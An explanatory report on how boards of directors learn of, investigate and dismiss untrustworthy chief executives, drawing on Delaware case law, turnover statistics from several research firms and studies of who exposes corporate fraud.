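# How well corporate boards detect and remove untrustworthy chief executives

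## What a board of directors can do about its chief executive

Shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee their company. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the business from day to day. It also sets the chief executive's pay and can dismiss them. Most directors of a large listed company have careers elsewhere or have retired from them, and they meet several times a year. The chief executive usually sits on the board too, and in the United States often chairs it.

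Boards do much of their work in committees. An audit committee oversees the accounts and the outside auditors, a compensation committee handles executive pay, and a nominating committee looks for new directors. Stock exchange rules generally require listed companies to have a majority of independent directors on the board and only independent directors on these committees. Independent directors are not employees and have no material business tie to the company. When some directors have a conflict of interest in a matter, such as an accusation against the chief executive, the board can hand it to a special committee of independent directors who have no such conflict.

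Company law in the United States is state law, and Delaware's matters far more than any other state's. Over two thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are incorporated there, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Annual Report Statistics*.

### How a dismissal works

Under section 141 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". A majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present at a meeting with a quorum can make a decision, unless the charter or bylaws require more. On a nine-member board, five directors can hold a meeting and three of the five can carry a vote. Under section 142, the bylaws or the board determine how long officers, including the chief executive, serve. Bylaws commonly let the board remove the chief executive at any time, with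 or without cause.

"Cause" means a serious fault, such as fraud, a crime or a wilful breach of duty. Where the bylaws allow dismissal without cause, it mainly affects severance pay and has little effect on the board's power to dismiss. A chief executive's contract typically defines cause narrowly and promises severance pay for dismissal on any other ground. Directors who suspect misconduct but cannot prove it may therefore still dismiss the chief executive with severance pay, or agree on a resignation. A departure that the board brought about is forced, even if the company announces it as voluntary.

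A dismissed chief executive can stay on as a director, because the power to remove directors belongs to the shareholders. Holders of a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove a director without giving a reason, though they normally need cause if the directors serve staggered terms. A chief executive who controls a majority of the votes, as some founders do through shares with extra voting rights, can therefore replace the directors who wanted to fire them.

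Procedural mistakes can defeat a board's attempt to remove its chief executive. Directors can act without a meeting only if every one of them consents in writing, so a chief executive with a board seat can prevent this by refusing to consent. In a 2007 case, three independent directors of U.S. Energy Systems agreed that their chief executive should be removed, and one of them told him so by telephone. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, ruled that he still held the job because the board had not met on the matter.

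Whether directors must warn the chief executive before raising a dismissal depends on the type of meeting. At a regular meeting they can raise it unannounced. The Delaware Supreme Court settled this in 2014 in a suit by Eldon Klaassen, the founder of Allegro Development. Law firm Potter Anderson's *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp* explains that directors need no notice of regular meetings. Klaassen had also waited seven months to sue. Justice Jacobs, writing for the court, held that any deception would at most have made the removal voidable, meaning that a court could undo it but that delay could defeat the claim.

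Removing an officer at a special meeting, which is called for a stated purpose, is riskier than at a regular meeting because a misleading notice can invalidate the removal. In October 2025 the Court of Chancery struck down the removal of two officers because the notice had misled them. The agenda suggested a bigger role for one of the men the other directors were about to remove, according to Delaware Litigation's *Bait and Switch Board Meeting Notice Renders Officer Removals Improper* (2025).

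The law is less clear on whether a chief executive who holds voting control is entitled to special warning. In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), two directors of a company close to running out of cash secretly arranged a rescue investment. At a single meeting, they approved it and fired the founder, who held over 70% of the votes. The court accepted that they had acted in good faith but undid their actions because the founder could have replaced them had he known of the plan. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026), a current judge on the same court, argues that the decision was wrong and that later Supreme Court rulings leave only a ban on deception. The Supreme Court has reinterpreted *Adlerstein* as a case about deception but has not rejected it, so a careful lawyer would still treat it as a risk.

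### What makes a chief executive untrustworthy

An untrustworthy chief executive deceives the board, investors or the public, or breaks rules or commitments in ways the board would act on if it knew. Four kinds of conduct fit this description, and they differ in who is likely to notice them.

False accounts that overstate profits or hide debts leave traces in bank balances, invoices and stock counts, which auditors and regulators can check. Personal misconduct, such as harassment or a hidden relationship with a subordinate, leaves few traces in the books, but at least one other person usually knows about it. At OptimisCorp, a physical therapy company, the board dismissed its chief executive after an investigation concluded that he had sexually harassed staff.

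Deception of the board itself, whether by lying or by withholding information, is harder to spot because the directors being deceived are the people responsible for judging the chief executive. In a 2025 case about the drug maker Teligent, shareholders alleged that the chief executive had known of regulatory problems and not reported them to the directors. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, the court let that claim go forward, which means the allegation was legally sufficient to proceed but had not yet been proved.

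The fourth kind is breaking public commitments, such as a promise about product safety. Outsiders can read the promise but usually cannot see whether the company keeps it. Breaking it may be legal, in which case no regulator or auditor investigates and the directors have to decide for themselves how much it matters. Companies that build advanced AI have made many such promises.

Klaassen lost his job at Allegro over weak financial performance (Posgate 2014), but poor results don't establish dishonesty, since an honest chief executive can do badly through misjudgment or bad luck. A board can see poor results in the accounts if they are accurate, but it can detect deception only by checking what the chief executive tells it. Good results are no evidence of candour either. Market Basket, the supermarket chain in Laster's case, prospered for years under a chief executive who, the judge found,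 stubbornly resisted the board's oversight.

### What the law requires of directors

Directors owe the company and its shareholders as a whole two duties, loyalty and care. Loyalty means acting for the company's good rather than their own or a favoured shareholder's. It includes good faith, meaning an honest belief that the decision serves the company. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide.

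When someone challenges a chief executive's dismissal, the court normally applies the business judgment rule. The court presumes that the directors were informed, honest and acting in good faith, and asks only whether their decision was rational. Laster quotes an earlier description of this as "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates". In the Market Basket case, the dismissed chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, had to overcome the rule by showing that at least two of the three directors who acted against him were conflicted, careless or in bad faith. He argued that they were serving his three sisters, who together held a majority of the votes. The judge found that the directors had consulted the sisters, which they were allowed to do, and had acted in the company's interest.

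A third duty, which courts treat as part of loyalty, applies before the board makes any decision. Lawyers call it the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. According to the law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), directors can breach it either by failing to set up a reasonable system for information to reach them, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it or respond to red flags. The board must therefore have a way to learn of a chief executive's misconduct, and directors may not knowingly ignore what they learn.

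Delaware courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort at oversight but require "neither omniscience nor infallibility," according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court revived a shareholder suit against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, which had sold contaminated ice cream to three people who died after eating it. The court held that the alleged facts supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety (Pusey 2019, *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived*). In 2021, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Court of Chancery let an oversight claim against Boeing's directors proceed. The board meanwhile overhauled its supervision of safety and created a committee for it. Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in January 2024, but the court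 dismissed that suit in August 2026.

The duty also covers personal misconduct. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery let a suit over sexual misconduct proceed against a company's directors and its chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026) calls sexual misconduct a rare basis for such a claim.

Courts almost never hold directors liable for poor oversight. A shareholder who sues over it does so on the company's behalf, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. The shareholder must therefore first show that asking the board to sue would be pointless, typically because at least half of its members face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. Many corporate charters also exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* describes a dispute in which such a clause left the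 shareholder with only a claim of bad faith, meaning a conscious dereliction of duty, and losing money on investments did not amount to that. To proceed with a bad-faith claim, a shareholder must allege what Skadden's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026) describes as "fairly extreme facts".

Few cases reach trial. Meta shareholders took an $8 billion claim to trial in July 2025, perhaps the first such trial involving a director of a listed company. The Blue Bell trial ended in March 2026, and days later Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described proving bad faith as "seemingly insurmountable". Some cases settle before trial, including one over the Blue Bell outbreak for $60 million in 2020.

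There are decent reasons for this leniency. Disasters tend to look foreseeable afterwards, and few sensible people would join a board if each disaster could bankrupt them. The statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, so a board that a chief executive has fooled is usually safe from liability. The business judgment rule usually protects a board that acts on its suspicions as well. Fear of a lawsuit therefore has little effect on whether directors act against a chief executive, though it does push them to set up a reporting system and read its reports.

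### Five steps and two errors

To deal with an untrustworthy chief executive, a board has to learn that something may be wrong, investigate it, decide what to do, remove the person if that is the decision, and hold to the decision when people push back. If the board fails at any of these five steps, the chief executive stays in place.

Market Basket, which has about ninety stores in New England, went through the sequence twice with the same chief executive, Demoulas. Laster's ruling was based on Demoulas's resistance to oversight and did not depend on any finding of fraud, so the case illustrates the steps rather than the behavior of a dishonest chief executive. In June 2014 a new board majority, backed by a majority of the shares, fired him for failing to give the directors information or meet with them. Employees walked out for weeks, customers stayed away, suppliers refused to fill orders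 and the stores eventually closed. The board had completed four steps but failed at the fifth when, with the company close to bankruptcy, the relatives who had backed the firing sold their shares to Demoulas and his sisters for $1.6 billion, and he returned as chief executive.

The second attempt took about six years. From 2019 the sisters replaced Demoulas's allies on the board one at a time, until independent directors held three of five seats. Even then, directors were slow to get information about the company. It had stopped giving the board annual budgets once it repaid a loan that required them. Directors found out about new property purchases when the public did. Demoulas's personal lawyer generally drafted the minutes, and she said she did so to protect management.

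In spring 2025 the three directors heard from two sources that Demoulas's lieutenants were preparing another walkout. They formed a committee that excluded his remaining ally on the board, suspended him and several members of his team, and hired a law firm to investigate. They dismissed him after the investigation did not clear him and mediation failed. They had planned in detail, with public relations advisers, for the fight they expected, and they asked the court to confirm the dismissal. The company continued to perform well under its finance chief as interim leader.

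A board can err by keeping a chief executive it should dismiss or by dismissing one it should keep. With the same evidence, a board that acts on weaker suspicions makes the first error less often and the second more often.

A warning sign can be hard for a board to act on, even if most untrustworthy chief executives show it. Suppose that 10 of 100 chief executives are untrustworthy, and that a warning sign appears for 8 of them and for 9 of the 90 honest ones. Of the 17 who show the sign, 9 would be honest. If boards fired all 17, most of the firings would be mistakes, but if they ignored the sign, 8 untrustworthy people would stay in charge.

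Investigating first can reduce both errors by giving the board better evidence. But an investigation takes time, which a chief executive who learns of it can use to rally staff or hide documents. Demoulas complained that the directors had suspended him on the basis of rumours. Laster answered that how much information to gather before acting is itself a business judgment, and that the rules of evidence do not apply in a boardroom. A board can suspend a chief executive while it investigates and reverse the suspension if the suspicion proves false, though the person's reputation may not recover.

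A mistaken dismissal is public at once. The share price may fall, employees may protest, and the directors have to explain themselves. A mistaken decision to keep a chief executive may stay hidden for years, or for good if nobody uncovers the misconduct. Even a court that hears all the witnesses tests only whether the directors acted honestly and rationally. "Only time will tell whether their decisions turn out well," Laster wrote of the Market Basket directors, and he added that nobody will ever know if another path might have been better.

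## How often boards dismiss chief executives for misconduct

In an ordinary year, roughly one in 600 to one in 150 chief executives of large listed companies lose their jobs over misconduct. The range is wide because researchers study different companies, define misconduct differently and often have to infer why an executive left. In 2018, at the height of the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment, the rate among the world's largest companies reached about one in 70.

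### The main counts

Strategy&, the strategy consulting arm of the accounting firm PwC, followed the world's 2,500 largest listed companies and from 2007 recorded why boards forced chief executives out. Its *Global findings 2016 CEO Success study* (2017) reports that dismissals for "ethical lapses" made up 3.9% of 1,336 successions in 2007–11 and 5.3% of 1,545 in 2012–16. Both totals exclude mergers and interim chief executives.

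Ethical lapses accounted for 39% of forced departures of chief executives in 2018, up from 26% in 2017, and were the most common reason for the first time, according to PwC's *CEO turnover at record high; successors following long serving CEOs struggling* (2019). There were 89 forced departures in total, according to Daily Herald's *More CEOs were forced out for ethical lapses in 2018*, so about 35 were for ethical lapses.

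Most of the apparent jump from 5.3% to 39% comes from comparing shares of different totals. The 5.3% is a share of all successions, including ordinary retirements, while the 39% is a share of forced departures only. Boards forced about 20% of successions in 2012–16, so ethical lapses accounted for roughly 26% of forced departures, the same as in 2017. In 2007–11 the share was about 12.5%. It rose between the two periods partly because dismissals for all other reasons fell from about 363 to 232, while dismissals for ethical lapses rose from about 52 to 82.

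In 2018, 59 chief executives left companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the Conference Board, a non-profit business research group. Eighteen left involuntarily, and five of those cases involved personal conduct, compared with one such dismissal from 2013 to 2017 (Lambert 2019, *#MeToo Pushes CEO Firings to a 15-Year High*).

exechange, a research firm that specialises in chief executive departures, covers the Russell 3000, an index of the 3,000 largest companies traded in the United States. exechange's *CEO ousters hit near-record high in 2025* (2025) found that 44 of 2,705 departures from 2017 to 2025, or 1.6%, came amid allegations of misconduct. Thirteen of the 44 were in 2018. Seven cases involved relationships with employees, six disrespectful behaviour, four breaches of fiduciary duty and two sexual misconduct. There was one case of bribery and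 one of private tax fraud. Another 14 involved unspecified violations of company standards. False accounting does not appear in the list at all, though the unspecified cases could include some.

The most detailed source is an academic paper, *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021), which sorted 4,141 departures by cause. The S&P 1500 adds medium-sized and smaller companies to the S&P 500. Coders read news coverage and regulatory filings on each departure and chose among eight categories. They classed 870 departures as dismissals for job performance and 153 as dismissals for "personal issues", meaning bad behaviour or breaches of policy, such as cheating on expenses. Dismissals for personal issues were 15% of all dismissals, and 4.4% of departures excluding mergers, interim appointments and undocumented cases. The team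 has since extended the data to three decades in *Open Sourced Database for CEO Dismissal 1992-2022* (2023).

### From shares to a yearly rate

The chance that a given chief executive loses the job over misconduct in a given year is lower than these percentages, because only some chief executives leave each year. The 2,500 companies had 1,545 successions in 2012–16, or 309 a year, which is 12.4% of the companies. Since 5.3% of those successions followed ethical lapses, about 0.7% of chief executives lost the job this way each year. The same calculation gives 0.4% for 2007–11.

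A direct count supports the method. *Are CEOs Less Ethical Than in the Past?* (Karlsson, Aguirre and Rivera, 2017), the article that accompanied the Strategy& data, reported 18 dismissals for ethical lapses in 2016, or 0.7% of 2,500 companies. In 2018 there were 35 such dismissals among 2,500 companies, or 1.4%. The method gives the same rate for 2018. Associations Now (2019) reported from the same study that 3.6% of companies worldwide forced out their chief executive that year, and 39% of 3.6% is 1.4%.

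| Source | Companies | Period | Misconduct dismissals a year | Share of companies a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy& | 2,500 largest worldwide | 2007–11 | about 10 | 0.4% |
| Strategy& | 2,500 largest worldwide | 2012–16 | about 16 | 0.7% |
| PwC | 2,500 largest worldwide | 2018 | about 35 | 1.4% |
| Conference Board, in Lambert | S&P 500 | 2013–17 | 0.2 | 0.04% |
| Conference Board, in Lambert | S&P 500 | 2018 | 5 | 1.0% |
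| Gentry and colleagues | S&P 1500 | 2000–18 | about 8 | 0.5% |
| exechange | Russell 3000 | 2017–25 | about 5 | 0.16% |

The S&P 1500 figure is probably a little too high, because the database keeps some companies after they drop out of the index. The Conference Board's 0.04% is based on a single dismissal in five years, so one or two more would have doubled or tripled it.

The American data are too thin to establish the new era of accountability that Karlsson and colleagues saw in the Strategy& numbers. In the United States and Canada, Strategy&'s percentages imply about 6 dismissals for ethical lapses in 2007–11 and 14 in 2012–16. In the S&P 1500 database, dismissals for personal issues fell from 39 to 28 between the same periods. Both sources give a yearly rate of a little under 0.4% of companies for 2012–16, but their rates for 2007–11 differ by a factor of more than three. The S&P 1500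 dismissals peaked earlier, with 13 in 2002, when WorldCom collapsed in an accounting fraud, and 15 in 2006, when many companies were under investigation for backdating stock options.

### 2025 and 2026

Strategy& has published no figure since its series peaked. In January 2026 the study's page, *What happens after a legendary CEO departs?*, still presented the 2018 edition. More recent American sources describe heavy turnover in 2025, with misconduct accounting for a small share of it.

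S&P 500 companies were on course to replace 13% of their chief executives in 2025, up from 10% in 2024, according to The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025). Spencer Stuart, a recruitment firm, counted 168 new chief executives across the S&P 1500, or about 11% of companies. exechange judged that boards had forced 39.8% of the year's departures in the Russell 3000, close to the record of 41.6% in 2024. If misconduct accounted for the same share of departures as in the Gentry database, about seven of the 168 changes would be dismissals for misconduct.

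Pressure from investors dissatisfied with strategy or returns was a more common cause of departure than misconduct. *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*, from the recruitment firm Russell Reynolds Associates, cites a Barclays count of 32 chief executives who resigned in 2025 within a year of an activist investor's campaign, a record. By late July that year, 41 chief executives had left S&P 500 companies. Herbst-Bayliss and Binnie (2025), in *The most precarious job in America's boardrooms*, attributed at least two of these exits to personal conduct, at the retailers Kroger and Kohl's. Kohl's had left the index in 2020, so the number among S&P 500 companies may be one.

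Kroger said it learned on February 21, 2025, of "certain personal conduct" by its chief executive, Rodney McMullen. He resigned in March after an investigation found that he had breached its ethics policy. The company said the conduct involved no other Kroger employees and was unrelated to its finances or operations (Fortune, 2025). Kohl's dismissed Ashley Buchanan after less than four months, saying he had steered the company into a multimillion-dollar consulting deal involving a woman with whom he had an undisclosed relationship. In September, Nestlé, the Swiss food company, dismissed Laurent Freixe over what it said was an undisclosed romantic relationship with a direct subordinate. The American series exclude Nestlé because it is a foreign company.

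Turnover then fell, with 101 chief executives leaving companies in the world's main stock indices in the first half of 2026, the lowest first-half total in nine years of tracking (O'Kelley and Combe, *Global CEO Turnover Index*, 2026). Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, runs a broader count that includes private companies, non-profits and government bodies. It recorded 920 exits in the same six months, down 26% (*June CEO exits ease to 138*, 2026). Four of the June exits involved allegations of professional misconduct (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger CEO Report*, 2026).

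*CEO Turnover Remains Flat; Companies More Likely to Choose External Replacement* (Food Logistics, 2025) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed three of nearly 1,900 chief executive exits to misconduct in the first eleven months of 2025. That count is almost certainly too low, because Kroger, Kohl's and Astronomer alone would make three. Astronomer is a private technology company whose chief executive left after a concert video of him embracing its head of human resources spread online. Challenger mostly sorts exits by the reasons companies announce. In Challenger's 2024 data, Fortune (2024) found 551 chief executives who "stepped down" and 496 who left with no reason given, compared with ten whose exits involved alleged professional or sexual misconduct.

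### What bends the counts

When a chief executive leaves, an American company must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, within four business days, but it has to report only the departure and its date, not the reason. About 31% of the announcements that exechange studied, more than 800, gave no reason. If one in twenty of these departures were for misconduct, the firm's count of 44 would nearly double.

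Companies also describe dismissals as resignations. Starbucks announced in August 2024 that Laxman Narasimhan was "stepping down". In a regulatory filing the next day, it called his departure a termination without cause. Nobody suggested misconduct in that case, but a company can use the same wording after misconduct. A resignation lets the company avoid a legal fight over whether the conduct amounted to cause.

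Researchers handle this uncertainty in different ways. exechange scores each departure against nine signs of pressure, including short notice, weak share price and faint praise from the board, and treats departures that score 8 or more as forced. Its estimate that boards forced a third of departures depends on inference, and its misconduct figure depends on allegations becoming public. Gentry and colleagues assumed that a departure was voluntary unless they found enough evidence against it, so their count of forced departures is likely to be low. They could identify many of their misconduct cases only when new information came out, sometimes long after the departure.

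They also compared their coding with three datasets from earlier research. The datasets differed on whether a departure was a dismissal 10% to 25% of the time. One classified the departure of the head of Automatic Data Processing, a payroll company, as a routine succession, although police had arrested him and charged him with domestic violence days before he left. Another recorded a routine succession at iGate, an outsourcing company that had fired its chief executive over sexual harassment allegations.

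A departure's category can change over time, even in a widely publicized case. Leslie Moonves resigned from the broadcaster CBS in September 2018 after allegations of sexual assault. In December the company announced that it would deny him severance, and Lambert's account lists him as fired for cause. Moonves denied any nonconsensual sexual relations, and his lawyer said the board's decision was without merit.

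Misconduct can also be a convenient public reason for dismissing an unsuccessful chief executive. When Best Buy's chief executive left in 2012, the electronics retailer said publicly that he had breached its conduct policy. Its sales had been falling for months, and Gentry and colleagues suggest that the board might have been more lenient in better times. They found no clear statistical link between dismissals for behaviour and a company's share returns or analyst ratings, but they had so few cases that they could easily have missed one.

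PwC's broad definition raises its count. It covers removal after a scandal or improper conduct "by the CEO or other employees", and its examples include environmental disasters. The count therefore includes chief executives who lied to the board, but also those who lost their jobs because engineers caused a spill or a foreign subsidiary paid bribes, and who may have done nothing dishonest themselves. Some of PwC's cases are therefore not dismissals of untrustworthy chief executives, and the published figures do not separate them from the rest.

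Strategy& determined the reason for each departure from press reports and other independent sources, which its consultants then checked, instead of accepting the company's own account. This corrects for euphemistic announcements, but it is more likely to find misconduct at companies that journalists follow closely. In North America and Western Europe in 2012–16, ethical lapses led to 7.8% of successions at the largest quarter of companies and between 2.4% and 3.3% in the other three quarters. Bigger companies may have more scandals, or reporters may find more of them there.

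In 2018, #MeToo made people more likely to report harassment and boards more likely to act on it. strategy+business' *Succeeding the long-serving legend in the corner office*, PwC's full account of that year, also cites more aggressive regulators and boards' growing intolerance of executive misconduct. exechange's count was 13 in 2018 and averaged about four a year in the other years from 2017 to 2025, so 2018 looks like a spike. The S&P 1500 database shows no spike, with eight dismissals for personal issues in 2018, but it lists unusually few departures of any kind for that year and may have been incomplete.

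### What a dismissal rate leaves out

Suppose that boards dismiss 0.5% of chief executives for misconduct each year. That is equivalent to removing half of those who commit serious misconduct if 1% do so in a year, but only one in twenty if 10% do. The dismissal rate therefore cannot show how well boards detect and remove untrustworthy chief executives without an independent estimate of how common misconduct is, and such estimates exist mainly for accounting fraud.

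Changes in the dismissal rate over time have the same problem. Karlsson and colleagues wrote that their data could not show whether wrongdoing had become more common, though they doubted it based on their consulting experience. Bill George, a former chief executive of the medical device maker Medtronic, took a similar view of the 2018 figures: "I don't think the conduct has changed, but the standards have changed." If he is right, boards in earlier years kept chief executives they would have dismissed in 2018.

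The counts also include some mistakes, because exechange counts departures amid allegations, which may be false. A board that removes an honest chief executive on weak suspicions therefore adds to the total. Directors also sometimes act only after a regulator, prosecutor or newspaper has made the facts public, so not every case shows that the board was vigilant.

Boards appear to take longer to dismiss chief executives for misconduct than for other reasons. In North America and Western Europe from 2007 to 2016, those forced out for ethical lapses had served a median of 6.5 years, compared with 4.8 years for other forced departures. Some may have behaved well for most of that time, but Strategy& suggests that good results may have shielded others from scrutiny, or that staff under a long-established leader may have come to see lapses as normal and stopped reporting them. If so, the misconduct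 could have gone on for years before the dismissal.

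## How misconduct by a chief executive comes to light

Boards are badly placed to discover a chief executive's misconduct themselves, because most of what directors read and hear at their periodic meetings comes from the chief executive or managers who report to that executive.

In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach analysed a year of board minutes from each of nine companies in which the Israeli government held a controlling stake. According to the NBER's summary of the paper, the minutes covered 155 board meetings, or about 17 per company, and 247 committee meetings. About two thirds of the issues the boards discussed concerned supervising management, but on 99% of issues the directors had only one option to consider. They disagreed with the chief executive on 3.3% of issues and asked for further information or an update on 8%.

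Nine state-controlled companies are a narrow sample, and directors who agree with an honest and competent chief executive are doing nothing wrong. At 63% of meetings, these boards asked for information, took an initiative or declined to vote with the chief executive at least once. However, directors who see a single proposal can judge whether it makes sense but usually cannot tell whether the facts behind it are true.

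Directors have some sources of information that do not depend on the chief executive. The audit committee hires the outside auditors, though they work largely from the company's own records. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, the committee must also give employees a confidential way to report doubts about the accounts.

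### Who finds corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each alleged fraud at a large American company between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 securities class actions, lawsuits in which shareholders together claim that a company misled them. Law firms file these suits almost automatically after a sharp fall in a share price, so a serious fraud is unlikely to be missed, but many of the suits are weak. They kept only domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases. They then removed suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and applied two smaller filters, which left 216.

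Almost all of these companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the frauds remain allegations. The allegations are also against companies, and their chief executives may not have taken part in every case.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the exposure. This was not always the person the press later credited. The Enron executive Sherron Watkins became famous as the company's whistleblower, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to stay anonymous, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against a company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before the news broke.

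| Who first exposed the alleged fraud | Cases | Share of all 216 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company itself (management or board) | 64 | 29.6% |
| Employees | 26 | 12.0% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 10.2% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 9.7% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 9.3% |
| Journalists | 20 | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 4.6% |
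| Customers or competitors | 7 | 3.2% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 2.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 2.3% |

Dyck and colleagues found that, of the 152 cases the company did not reveal itself, employees revealed 17% and journalists 13%. The journalists' share rises to 24% when the researchers weight each case by the size of its fines and settlements. Journalists have more to gain from a scandal at a famous company.

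One study of corporate fraud grouped boards with management, in a category for frauds revealed by the company's own announcement or an executive's resignation. Most of the 64 cases in that category followed a change of management or a financial crisis that forced a restructuring. New managers who review a predecessor's books have a strong incentive to report what they find, and a board that then announces the fraud may not have detected it. Sitting boards therefore caught at most 30% of the frauds in the study, and probably far fewer.

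The sample leaves out some of the boards' successes, because a fraud that directors stop early may never lead to a lawsuit. Companies also revealed their own problems more often in other samples. They were the source in 49% to 58% of cases on a government list of corrected accounts, and in 71% of a set of SEC enforcement cases. Those samples contain many smaller companies, which fewer journalists and analysts follow, and the government list includes many honest errors that nobody had a motive to hide.

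Auditors have better access to a company's records than any other outsider, but they tend to lose the client when they expose a fraud. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed one lost the account within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed the fraud. Among frauds exposed by outsiders or employees, the share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after Sarbanes-Oxley. The law moved the hiring of auditors from management to the audit committee, but it also changed much else, so the cause of the rise is unclear.

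### How much fraud nobody finds

Counting exposed frauds does not show how many stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the hidden share using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms and audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After Enron's accounting scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to check the existing books. Journalists and short sellers also searched those clients for similar frauds.

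The estimate starts from a simple relationship:

share of companies caught = share committing fraud × share of frauds detected

The researchers could observe only the share of companies caught committing fraud. They therefore assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among its former clients. If both assumptions hold, the share of Andersen clients caught equals the share of all companies committing fraud. Dividing the share of other companies caught by the share of Andersen clients caught then gives the share of frauds that come to light under normal scrutiny.

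The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. It counted only misconduct that came to light by the end of 2003 and had begun before December 2001, too early for fear of the new scrutiny to have deterred it. The case numbers below are calculated from the study's published totals and ratios. A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already issued.

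| Type of alleged misconduct | Andersen clients caught (of 353) | Other companies caught (of 2,404) | Share detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

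New auditors can find false accounts, but they are unlikely to uncover something like price fixing, which can also lead to a class action. The best estimate of the share of frauds detected is therefore based on the first two rows. It is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45, so about two frauds in three stay hidden.

In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing an alleged securities fraud that later came to light. If about a third (0.33) of such frauds come to light, the full yearly rate was about 10%, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. A 2021 draft, *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?*, put the rate at 11%. The same calculation gives 41% for companies with misreported accounts, but that includes many minor errors.

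The estimate would be too high if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies. If they had been 1.5 times as likely to commit fraud, the detected share would be about 0.5 and the yearly rate about 7%. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures of fraud or fraud risk, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. Slightly more of Andersen's clients restated their accounts (16.4% against 13.7%), but the gap could be due to chance. Andersen had about twice the usual proportion of utilities and fewer banks, but leaving out one industry at a time did not change the overall result. In 2004–06, after the special scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of exposed misconduct, though there were too few class actions for a firm comparison.

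The researchers call their 10% figure a lower bound because any frauds the extra scrutiny missed would make the true rate higher. But other errors could make the figure too high. New auditors who feared blame may have insisted on correcting borderline accounts that no court would call fraudulent, which would inflate the restatement figures. The 10% also comes from applying a detection share for false accounts to class actions, many of which concern other matters. With the class actions' own detection share of 0.47, the rate is 7.2%.

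Other methods mostly give similar or higher figures. In one survey of 169 finance chiefs, 18% of companies managed their earnings to misrepresent performance, and a model that scores accounts for signs of manipulation gave the same figure. *Fraud Power Laws*, a later accounting paper, reports a range of 10% to 22% of companies a year from earlier studies. Stock option backdating bears more directly on the people at the top. From 1996 to 2005, chief executives or directors at 12% of listed companies received options on the day of the month when the share price was lowest. Hardly anyone outside the companies understood the practice until an academic drew attention to it in 2005.

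These rates are far above the roughly 0.5% of chief executives whom boards dismiss for misconduct each year. The exposed frauds lasted about two years on average, so if 10% of companies are committing fraud in any year, about 5% begin one each year. If a third of those come to light, boards learn of about 1.7% a year, still more than three times the dismissal rate. Part of the remaining gap arises because a chief executive may not have known of the fraud, and because some dismissals are counted as resignations.

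### Why executives' frauds last longer

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It includes only frauds in which people enriched themselves at their employer's expense. Nine in ten involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets, and 6% involved false financial statements.

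Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips and so exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds. Customers gave 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%.

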